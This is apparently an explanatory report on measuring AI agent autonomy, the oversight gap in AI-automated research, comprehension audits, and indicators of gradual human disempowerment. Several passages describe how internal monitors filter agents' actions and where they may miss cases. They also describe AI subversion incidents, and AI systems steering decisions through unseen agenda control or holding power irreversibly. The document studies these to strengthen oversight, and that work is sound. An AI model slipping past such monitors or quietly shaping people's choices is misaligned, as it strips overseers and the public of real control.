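Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mostly concerns programmers. It measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one run in 1,000 exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

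The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. Run length can also fall because models get faster. If a new model works twice as fast, a 40-minute task takes 20 minutes, even though people have delegated just as much work. Run length is therefore a poor measure of human control unless analysts also record how much work the agent did in that time.

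The study also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for people who had completed around ten sessions. The rise in automatic approval therefore doesn't by itself show that people gradually stop supervising the agent.

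Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and watch the work, intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, particularly since the company's later trial found that people who approved each command missed most of the dangerous ones. But the interruption rate depends on whether it is measured per run or per action. If a new user's runs contain ten actions each and an experienced user's contain 40, the new user interrupts once in 200 actions and the experienced user once in about 440. The experienced user then intervenes more often per run but less than half as often per action.

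Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. Users interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction in about 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. A better indicator would count only the interruptions that prevented a mistake, though someone would have to judge which ones did.

The comparison also doesn't follow the same people over time. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

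Anthropic also examined other companies' agents that run on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the simplest actions and 67% of the most complex ones, such as those taken to write a compiler. These figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none. People are less involved in the work that is hardest to check afterwards, because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

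Anyone who extends these series will need to account for auto mode, Claude Code's automated check on commands. Anthropic has since made it the default, so a later increase in unattended sessions will partly result from that decision.

An internal Anthropic study published in October 2026 provides a later measurement, but only for the company's own staff. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, in March 2026 AI agents at the company worked more total hours than people for the first time. By August, agents under employees' direction were working six times as many hours as the employees. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

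The sixfold figure indicates how much agent work there is to check. It does not mean that people do only a seventh of the useful work, because an hour of an agent's work is not necessarily useful. A Russian news report on the study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take some teams over half their working week.

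### The oversight gap

AI companies increasingly use AI to develop the next AI models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure whether people can keep up with this research. It defines oversight as the extent to which people understand the research and exercise informed control over it, for example by finding errors in the AI's work. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets.

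Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 changes a month that need careful review, and its staff properly review 800, leaving 200 that are not. A year later, AI agents produce 5,000 such changes a month, and the staff, with better tools, properly review 1,500. That is nearly twice as many as before, but the number not properly reviewed has grown to 3,500.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish the oversight an organisation achieves from its capacity for oversight, which includes its experts, their time and their monitoring tools. A company may have enough experts and still skip reviews to save money. Hiring more reviewers would help a company that lacks capacity, but not one that chooses not to use the reviewers it has.

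Automation can narrow or widen the gap. AI might make fewer errors than people, leave more detailed records, and free researchers to spend more time checking. But it may also produce more work than they can read, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes. If AI also speeds up progress, each decision could have larger consequences and so need more oversight. Nobody can work out the net effect from theory, so the researchers propose 14 metrics, five of which bear most directly on oversight.

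| Metric | What it would help show | Effort for a company |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still settle the most important questions | Fairly low |
| Researchers' use of time | How much time people spend checking AI's work | Fairly low |
| Lists of AI permissions | What agents may do without asking | Fairly low |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI systems undermine the research or its controls | Higher |
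| Reviews of past defects | Which errors got past the checks, and for how long | Highest |

The researchers recommend reading the metrics together. A company might reasonably use AI for more high-stakes decisions if the number of serious defects stayed low, but an increase in both would be worrying.

Their list also includes surveys that ask staff how much faster AI makes them, which are easy to run but produce results that are hard to trust. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the wording of the questions, and earlier research in which people gave poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys.

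### How much of its own development Claude does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also published its own figures, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work.

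Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated the shares from internal messages and other work records. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, and it collaborated or led in more than 90%. It did not reach level 5 in any area the company measured.

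The increase is striking even if the index, which Anthropic calls a prototype, is imprecise. But a task moves from level 3 to level 4 when staff start giving general instructions instead of close direction, and many tasks may have made that move at about the same time. The increase therefore does not mean that Claude did 26 times as much work in August. The 90% figure is already near the top of its scale, so it has little room to rise and would give little warning of further change.

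The figures on oversight are harder to interpret. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agents took it. In August, it analysed more than one billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person.

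People therefore reviewed about one in 2,000 flagged records. That might be enough if the automated filters send reviewers almost all the cases that matter, but otherwise it might be far too few. As with the override rates in Spain, a low number is consistent with either possibility. Anthropic could test the filters by planting known cases of misbehaviour among the agents' work and publishing how many reached a person.

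The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports Anthropic's disclosure that its engineers delivered eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that went into the company's products. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that a later stock-market filing put the volume of code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level and Claude's share at over 90%.

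If the two disclosures counted code in similar ways, Claude's share rose by only about ten percentage points while the amount of code it wrote per engineer grew roughly sixfold. The share is more widely quoted, but the volume is a better guide to how much someone has to check. Neither measures the value of the code. According to a 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, AI lets people easily produce a lot of low-value code. Its author guessed that engineers might become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

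Anthropic has also published something close to a review of past defects, in which it tested its automated code reviewer on the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the reviewer would have caught about a third of those bugs in time, so most would still have needed another safeguard.

Outside assessors have had some access to internal company data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used such data and staff interviews to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Diario Popular's summary, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, the estimated rate was about twice that of a baseline period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration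 to the use of AI. Some employees said in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

METR acknowledged that progress might have been unusually slow during its baseline period. If the normal rate were one and a half times the baseline rate, a doubling of the baseline rate would be an increase of only about a third over the normal rate. Readers cannot check whether progress was unusually slow, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others speed up too.

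### Human review of open-source AI code

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied 2,135 collections of code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They avoided the problem of secrecy by using open-source projects, whose code and review records anyone can read. Programmers on these projects submit each change for others to review and comment on before it is added to the shared code.

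The researchers compared October 2025 to June 2026 with a fixed baseline, the first quarter of 2024. Chatbots and tools that complete a line of code already existed then, but the researchers found no traces of AI coding agents. To treat old and new changes equally, they counted only reviews and comments from the first eight weeks after someone submitted a change.

By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of submitted changes carried a trace of AI, such as a label that a coding agent adds automatically. The true share is higher, because some tools leave no trace and programmers can remove the traces that others leave.

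The table leaves out accounts that submit changes in bulk. The last two rows follow from the monthly figures that Bodkin and colleagues published.

| | Early 2024, no detected AI | October 2025, no detected AI | June 2026, no detected AI | June 2026, detected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that another person reviewed | 78% | 82% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 2.86 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
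| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 466 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The review rate for changes without detected AI use barely moved, but comments per 1,000 lines fell by 54% in this group, and in June 2026 the rate for changes with detected AI use was 64% below the baseline. A manager who tracked only the first number would have missed both declines.

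Much of the decline in comments per line comes from larger changes, since comments per change fell by only about a quarter. A reviewer who makes one comment on 603 lines rather than 366 may be reading less closely, or the extra lines may be routine and need little discussion. The researchers counted automatically generated files as ordinary code, which makes the second explanation more plausible. Automated tools may also fix small mistakes before a person sees them. The figures suggest that people pay less attention to each line, as Bodkin and colleagues say, but they don't establish that more errors get through.

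The comment rate also shows the value of an old baseline. For code without detected AI use, it fell from 1.96 to 1.82 between March and June 2026, a 7% decline that is easy to dismiss as chance. The decline is 36% when measured from October 2025 and more than 50% when measured from early 2024. The early 2024 comparison is possible because the programmers' records survived.

AI-written changes got fewer reviews than others, but the difference disappears when projects with more regular contributors are weighted more heavily. So it seems to come from particular projects that handle many changes rather than from a general habit of trusting AI.

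Human review fell most steeply among 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, each with at least 300 accepted changes in some quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% in June 2026, so some of the drop comes from new projects. The researchers chose the accounts by volume and do not know how much of their code AI wrote.

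Bulk accounts also became more common. When their changes are included, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from about 76% to 68%. The review rate can therefore stay stable among ordinary programmers while falling across the whole project.

Open-source projects are also only a rough guide to what happens inside the leading companies, which have different staff, tools and reasons to hurry.

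### Asking people to explain their work

Comments are an indirect sign of whether people understand the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly with comprehension audits, in which researchers explain their work to independent examiners without AI help. Bodkin and colleagues consider this more urgent because relying on AI can reduce understanding. In experiments they cite, programmers who learned a new software library with AI understood it less well and, on average, saved little time.

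The auditors choose a substantial piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study its records before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody can prepare. For up to about 90 minutes, they ask how the work was designed, what the code does, how it can fail and what the results mean. For each important question, at least one person on the team must give an adequate answer. The team does not have to explain model behavior that the field does not understand.

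In an invented example, a team builds software that automatically selects the best version of a model. The team's leader describes the design well and says the software excludes test runs that stop early from the ranking. When auditors ask to see the code that does this, a colleague discovers that the software instead fills in the missing scores with average ones. A run that stopped early could therefore have ranked first, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although other people had reviewed every change to the code.

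A second team passes even though it never found the cause of a strange test result. Its engineer can list the likely causes, admits not knowing which is right, and explains why the team moved on. The auditors recommend better methods but do not treat a poor scientific judgement as a lack of understanding.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a minor gap by a deadline, or fail. After a failure, the team must stop developing the work, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until the team demonstrates that it understands. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place meanwhile. If the meeting does not happen in time, the work goes on hold as if the team had failed.

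Auditors could not examine everything, so they would take a sample. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). At a failure rate of 10%, the same chance requires 44 audits, and at 5% it requires 90. The formula assumes that audits are random and that one failure does not make another more likely.

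Seventeen audits a quarter would be a modest burden, but a company could learn from them only whether it has a large problem. If 5% of its work would fail an audit, it would have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure, so it could not tell from a single failure whether the rate is 5% or 25%. If all 17 teams passed, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 16%. To detect a gradual increase, the company would need to combine several quarters of random audits and keep them separate from audits of work that already looked suspicious.

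### Objections to the audits

The most basic objection is that nobody fully understands modern AI models, so no team could pass. Bodkin and colleagues respond by requiring no more understanding of a model's inner workings than is typical in the industry. That is reasonable now, but it sets a moving baseline, which will drop if researchers across the industry come to understand less. A written standard from 2026, with recorded examples of passing answers, would help prevent this.

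The researchers say no one has yet shown that AI checking can adequately replace human understanding of the work. Some people would question whether humans need that understanding if AI can check the work. The Claude Code trial supports this objection for routine commands, where the automated check did far better than people. The objection is less persuasive for the design of the next model, because people who do not understand the design have no independent way to tell whether the checker is working.

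Audits could also be used to blame staff for a workload their managers imposed. The proposal therefore makes the organisation responsible for fixing a failure and forbids using it against individuals in performance reviews. This may be hard to achieve when a failure delays an important release and everyone knows which team caused it.

Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail its teams, and competition may push companies to make the audits easier. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that an outside body should oversee the auditors and that companies should not choose their own auditors. They also favour eventually making audits compulsory, but few organisations yet have the expertise to carry them out.

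The biggest weakness is that nobody has tried these audits at a leading AI company. The researchers propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting preparation such as training the auditors. Two auditors would grade each team separately, and the researchers want them to agree at least 90% of the time. If the auditors found few gaps, however, the pilot could not show whether the company's staff understand their work or the test is too easy.

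### Measurements that oblige nobody to act

Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits partly because existing metrics have no consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on their automated research, including how often people have to intervene in agents' tasks. But the researchers found that neither has proposed levels at which such figures would trigger limits. The pause conditions in company safety frameworks have so far concerned other things, such as a model's dangerous capabilities.

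In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one respondent reasonably worried that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the danger it stands for. For example, a limit on the share of work that Claude leads could stop safe automation and miss a small amount of dangerous automation. But without any agreed level, that share could rise from 26% to 60% and Anthropic would have no duty even to explain the change.

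## Measuring human influence over institutions and societies

Anthropic's figures describe one company's research, whereas gradual disempowerment concerns the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for all three, including AI's share of GDP, the share of widely consumed content that people make, and the complexity of legislation. Analysts can already roughly estimate some of these, but each indicator can change when people's influence hasn't, and can fail to register a loss of influence.

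### AI's share of the economy

AI's share of GDP matters because firms and governments may serve people less well once they need fewer human workers and taxpayers.

Official statistics on the AI economy are at an early stage. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) describe work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP. They note that most research has covered the uses of AI and that little is known about its production. The bureau's director, Arora (2026), promised in June to release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year.

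*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US "AI GDP" was about $250 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.8% of the American economy, according to a summary from PIIE (2026), an economics institute in Washington. Adjusted for quality, it was growing by about 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. The two figures give such different impressions because AI is getting cheaper so fast. If the price of a given amount of AI work fell as quickly as the amount grew, AI could do 27 times as much work while its share of GDP stayed below 1%.

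The share also leaves out most of what happens in the firms that use AI. Suppose a law firm earns £2 million a year and pays half of it to ten lawyers on equal salaries. It then replaces eight of them with an AI subscription that costs £20,000 a year. The AI company receives only 1% of the firm's revenue, but wages fall from 50% of revenue to 10%. Labour's share of national income is therefore the better indicator, and agencies have decades of data on it. But it also moves for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker unions, so a fall would mean that the economy depends less on workers without showing why.

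Other economic figures are easier to find but are weaker measures of human influence. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports estimates that AI investment caused 92%, 39% or none of US growth in 2025. Much of the disagreement concerns imported chips, since GDP excludes imports and computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of a data centre. If chipmakers moved production from Asia to Arizona, AI would contribute more to US GDP even if people handed no decisions to AI. According to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*, AI-related capital spending has grown by about 1.2% of GDP since early 2020, less than the 1.5% over the same length of time in the 1990s internet boom. People still made the decisions during that boom, so heavy investment in a technology does not by itself show that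 they have lost influence.

Adoption surveys also don't show how much decision-making businesses hand over to AI. TechInformed reports that just over 21% of US businesses said they used AI in the second quarter of 2026. A bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot and a lender that lets AI refuse loans would each count as one user.

### Content made by people

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to automated crawlers contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate counts pages, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are interested in what people widely read and watch. If nine AI-written pages have ten readers each and one human-written page has 10,000, AI wrote 90% of the pages but less than 1% of what people read. Measuring what people read and watch would require audience figures, which the platforms hold.

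Errors in the software that detects AI text can also change the result. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) classified 11.2% of the publications it analysed as having AI-generated text in March 2025. But the detector had flagged up to 2.2% of papers a month before generative AI was popular, and it flagged only 40% of the papers that disclosed using AI. An analyst can correct for both kinds of error:

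true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With a false alarm rate of 1%, the true share would be (0.112 − 0.01) ÷ (0.40 − 0.01), or about 26%. This figure is rough because researchers who disclose AI use may differ from those who hide it. If a better detector caught 80% of AI text, it would flag about 22% of the same papers, so the published figure would almost double without any change in how people write. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* corrects for these errors and finds that the raw detector substantially overestimated the share of AI text from before commercial chatbots. Anyone who sets a baseline for content should therefore keep the original texts and run each new detector on them.

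Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would identify only who wrote the words. A person might supply every idea in an essay and let AI phrase it, or write a post by hand that nobody sees because an AI system ranks it last.

### The complexity of legislation

Legal complexity is worth tracking because it is hard for people to control laws they cannot understand. Parliaments publish their laws, so analysts can count the words, exceptions and cross-references in them going back many decades. But tax codes were long and tangled well before AI. A law can also be short because it leaves the decisions to someone or something else. For example, a one-sentence law telling officials to set rents with an approved AI system would score as simple.

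A direct test would be more useful. The ministry could give officials and members of parliament the text of a law and a few real cases, and ask them to work out without AI help what the law requires. If most of them managed it in 2026 and few did in 2031, the ministry would have evidence of a loss, whatever the length of the law.

The public website *Tracking AI Influence* collects metrics of AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems, along with news about gradual disempowerment. This may help people notice slow trends. But figures on spending, adoption and AI-written text mostly measure how much people use AI, so they could all rise without showing whether anyone had lost power.

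### Who can settle a decision

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, measure influence by who can settle a decision. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

A coalition is decisive between options x and y if the whole group chooses x whenever every member of the coalition prefers x to y, whatever the others want. It is minimal if removing any member would end that power. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a mathematical paper on combining conflicting beliefs, distinguishes coalitions that are decisive only between particular alternatives from those that are decisive in general. If a decisive coalition has only one member, that member is called a dictator.

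Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways people can lose influence. An institution can remove people from its decisions, give AI systems a part in making them, or let AI systems shape which options people see.

Suppose the town council's planning committee has five members and decides by majority. Any three can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. The council then adds two AI members with full votes. A majority is now four of seven, which gives 35 minimal coalitions, only five of them all human. Later the council replaces two councillors with AI members, one at a time.

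| Committee | Minimal coalitions | All human | All AI | People needed to win if every AI opposes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| 5 people, 2 AIs | 35 | 5 | 0 | 4 of 5 |
| 4 people, 3 AIs | 35 | 1 | 0 | All 4 |
| 3 people, 4 AIs | 35 | 0 | 1 | Impossible |

The last replacement matters most. Four people can outvote three AIs if the people all agree, but once one of them is replaced, the remaining three can't get their way even by agreeing, and the four AIs can decide alone. Someone tracking only the share of seats held by people would see it fall from 57% to 43%, no larger a drop than the one before.

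The share of all-human coalitions is also flawed, because it exaggerates the first change. It drops from 100% to 14% when the two AIs join, although people still hold five of the seven seats and nothing can pass without at least two of them. The last column is easier to interpret and, for a large body, easier to calculate. A parliament of 101 equal members has about 2 × 10^29 minimal coalitions, but the number of people who would have to agree is still simple to work out.

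Tracking who belongs to the minimal coalitions is not enough on its own either. If the council had removed two of the original five councillors and added no AIs, every minimal coalition would still have been entirely human, but two people could have settled a decision that used to take three. Tracking the size of the coalitions would reveal this change.

The table treats the AI members as independent, but in practice they might be copies of one model and always agree. Suppose the first two AIs to join always vote the same way, while each of the five councillors votes as if by tossing a coin. The AIs are then on the winning side 81% of the time and each councillor 63%, down from 69% before the AIs joined. With four identical AIs and three people, the AIs always win, and their bloc is the only minimal winning coalition.

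Moon and Boudreaux call this kind of arrangement a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They suggest using it to monitor how far an institution is from irreversible loss. But a junta of three generals who must all agree also has one minimal coalition, so the condition describes concentrated power in general. An evaluator has to check the coalition's members to tell whether people or AIs hold that power.

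Counting coalitions also cannot establish that a loss of human control is irreversible. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons for irreversibility: AIs in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complex and costly. Each reason could apply more or less strongly in a given case. For example, councillors outnumbered by AIs on a committee cannot vote them off, but the full council might still be able to abolish the committee.

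Some outcomes have no decisive coalition behind them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) mention two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a book cost over $23 million, which neither seller wanted. *Human empowerment in an AI society* makes the same point about nations in an arms race. Every government in such a race could keep an all-human cabinet and still be unable to stop.

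### Human votes on an AI's options

Coalition counts can also miss agenda control, in which an AI system has no vote but shapes the options that people vote on. Suppose the original five councillors must decide what to do with an empty site. Two rank houses first, then a park, then a market. Two rank the park first, then the market, then houses. The fifth ranks the market first, then houses, then the park.

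Houses beat the park by three votes to two, the park beats the market by four to one, and the market beats houses by three to two. No option beats both of the others, so the order of voting decides the result. If an AI system schedules the park against the market first, the park wins and then loses to houses. If houses face the market first, the market wins and then loses to the park. If houses face the park first, houses win and then lose to the market. Whoever sets the order can choose any of the three outcomes, even though the councillors vote honestly every time and all ten minimal coalitions remain human.

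Moe (2005), in *Power and Political Institutions*, recalls that social choice theorists had shown before the 1980s that voting can let almost any alternative beat any other if someone manipulates it in the right way. Changing the result by choosing the order of votes works only if the councillors' preferences run in a circle. If a majority had preferred the park to each of the other options, no order of honest votes could have defeated it.

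An AI system can steer a decision by leaving out an option, whatever the people deciding prefer. If it never mentions the park, the councillors choose the market, and there is no vote on the park for anyone to dispute. Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" for this reason. Options can also be left out without bad intent. A system that shortlists three of 200 possible designs has to omit 197, and busy councillors will welcome the shorter list.

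The council can still check whether the AI's shortlist leaves out options that councillors want. Each quarter, planners who have not seen the shortlist could add their own options for 20 randomly chosen decisions, without labelling who proposed each option. If councillors pick a planner's option in one case out of 20 in 2026 and in eight out of 20 in 2031, the shortlist probably leaves out more of what they want than it used to. The test would fail if the planners had got their ideas from the same AI system.

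People can also keep their votes but stop using their own judgement. If three of the five councillors always follow the same AI adviser, the adviser decides every vote, even though the count of coalitions doesn't change. Boudreaux therefore also wants to track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions each system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making.

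### Adoption is not disempowerment

One objection to all these measurements is that people often gain power by delegating. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and that many people would welcome the help. Even Boudreaux says his own agency seems to have grown, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to make.

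Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A driver who follows a navigation system no longer chooses the turns but still chooses the destination. If the system also finds a way around a closed road, the driver is more likely to arrive. Following the system would still be a loss for someone who wanted to learn the streets.

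*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people often describe arrangements in which AI does much of a task and they keep authority at the important decision points. It distinguishes how much of the task AI carries out, how involved the person stays, and how far AI directs the activity. People who wanted AI to lead also tended to want more automation, but wanting to collaborate with AI was not linked to wanting more automation. Adoption figures mostly record how much AI carries out, but how far AI directs the activity is a closer measure of disempowerment.

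Delegation to AI could spread influence more fairly. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews a model in which artificial delegates stand in for absent members of a group. Influence became more equal, minorities got their way more often, and outcomes matched those under full turnout. These findings come from a simulation and depend on the delegates representing people faithfully. Even so, the coalition counts would have recorded each delegate as a loss of human control.

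The objection holds for adoption figures and partly for coalitions, but a measurement is still needed to distinguish people who rely on AI while choosing their own goals from people who no longer choose them.

### Measuring power directly

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests trying formal definitions of power, but warns that a person hardly gains any power if an AI gives them a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons.

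Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that handles this case. They ask how many different goals a person could attain, and how reliably, given what the person knows:

individual power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

Each C is the person's chance of attaining one possible goal, reduced if attaining the goal would take a long time. Squaring the chances gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power.

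Suppose the remote has seven buttons, each of which produces one outcome, and the person can also leave things as they are. Ignoring delay, labelled buttons let the person achieve any of eight goals with certainty, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Without labels, the person has a one-in-seven chance of picking the right button. The squared probabilities of success then sum to 1 + 7 × (1/7)², or about 1.14, which gives about 0.2 bits. An older measure, empowerment, measures how much a person's actions could in principle determine what happens next. It gives 3 bits in both cases because it ignores what the person knows.

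Heitzig and Potham also combine individual scores using a formula that penalises inequality. In a simple version, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the average is still 3 but the combined score falls to 0.9. This would help distinguish a general gain from one that goes to a few owners of AI systems.

An agency would struggle to calculate Heitzig and Potham's measure for a real town. The agency would need a list of possible goals, and a tenant's wish to stay in a flat would count no more than a preference about the colour of the door. Splitting one goal into ten would raise the score. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as an objective for AI systems and have so far analysed it in simplified situations. At present, it is more useful for exposing bad indicators, such as a count of the options on a screen, than for producing an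 official statistic.

Predictability is easier to test. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes that people are less empowered if they are less able to predict important features of how a system behaves. The council could ask its officers to guess what the AI will recommend before they see the answer, and score their guesses. Low scores would be a reason to worry that officers cannot supervise the system, although a good assistant may also find solutions that nobody expected. High scores would be little evidence that officers could change the system, since a prisoner can predict the guard's rounds perfectly without being able to alter them.

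### What people say about their own power

Researchers could ask people whether AI has given them more control. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu et al., 2026) draws on diaries, interviews and visits with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their lives. One business owner felt that AI had taken her from "60 percent" of her potential to over 80, even though a chatbot had promised her an investor presentation and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it.

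Participants' sense of greater agency may be accurate, and some pointed to better pay or an escape from a bad relationship. But the researchers, several of whom work at Google, warn that feeling more agency may not bring lasting capacity or material effects. All the participants already used chatbots daily, so the study could not show how people who had given up on chatbots felt. The participants with the least stable lives reported the largest gains.

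The reported gains were also mostly personal. People rarely felt more able to influence society, and one German participant spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to it. Scores on a survey that covered only whether AI made people feel capable could therefore rise for years while their influence over institutions fell. Researchers running a national survey should ask separately whether people can get a benefits decision changed, or expect an election to alter policy, and compare the answers with actual outcomes.

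### Whether people can take a decision back

Reversibility is the most promising of the proposed answers because it distinguishes useful delegation from dependence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people, like the housing minister whose staff could not write a different law, could keep formal authority after permanently losing any realistic way to restore their influence.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require them to keep the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation. A housing ministry that takes advice from an AI could test this by asking a team once a year to draft, without AI, a rent law that departs from that advice. It would record how long the draft took and how many serious errors outside lawyers found. If the work took six weeks in 2026 and 30 in 2031,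 the ministry would have lost much of its ability to change course, even if nobody had wanted to do so in the meantime.

Average accuracy in a drill can hide differences in how well people handle the cases that AI gets wrong. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes two ways of learning that leave people equally accurate without AI, at 68%, but not equally good at these cases. If two officers each decide 68 of 100 files correctly and the AI fails on ten of the files, an officer who gets nine of those ten right is a far better safeguard than one who gets two right. The drill should therefore include cases on which the AI has failed, much like a seeded-error test.

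Mathematical models offer some reasons to start measuring early. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) presents a model in which people's starting skill and delegation habits can determine whether they keep their skill or come to rely too much on AI. Adding a small penalty for delegating lets people keep their skill from a wider range of starting points. On the model's scale from 0 to 1, a penalty of 0.08 makes an AI with a skill of 0.9 as attractive as one with a skill of 0.7 would be without the penalty.

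*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models people who have lost nearly all their skill and concludes that they can recover it, but extremely slowly, on a timescale 100 times the normal learning time. That may be too pessimistic, because learning in the model speeds up as skill returns. If people stopped delegating altogether, the model's growth equation would give them half of full skill after about 4.6 normal learning times. The harder problem may be to stop delegating for that long while the work still has to be done. The model is not a forecast for a real office.

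Not every skill lost to AI matters. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) calls reliance on AI "governable dependence" when people can observe it, it suits their role, and it preserves the abilities they still need. For example, an officer who hears appeals needs to be able to judge a planning file, but may not need to be able to format the decision letter.

People also depend irreversibly on many things that do not control them. A hospital could not go back to working without electricity, but its staff still decide which patients to treat. A drill should therefore test whether people can change a system's aims, as well as whether they can manage without it. If the housing minister can get a different law by instructing a rival AI system, the ministry is less dependent on its current supplier, though it may be just as dependent on AI.

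A drill in one office will also overstate how easily a whole country could recover. A council that loses its planners can hire from its neighbours, but not if every council stopped training planners in the same five years. Each may have assumed that the others were keeping the skill alive.

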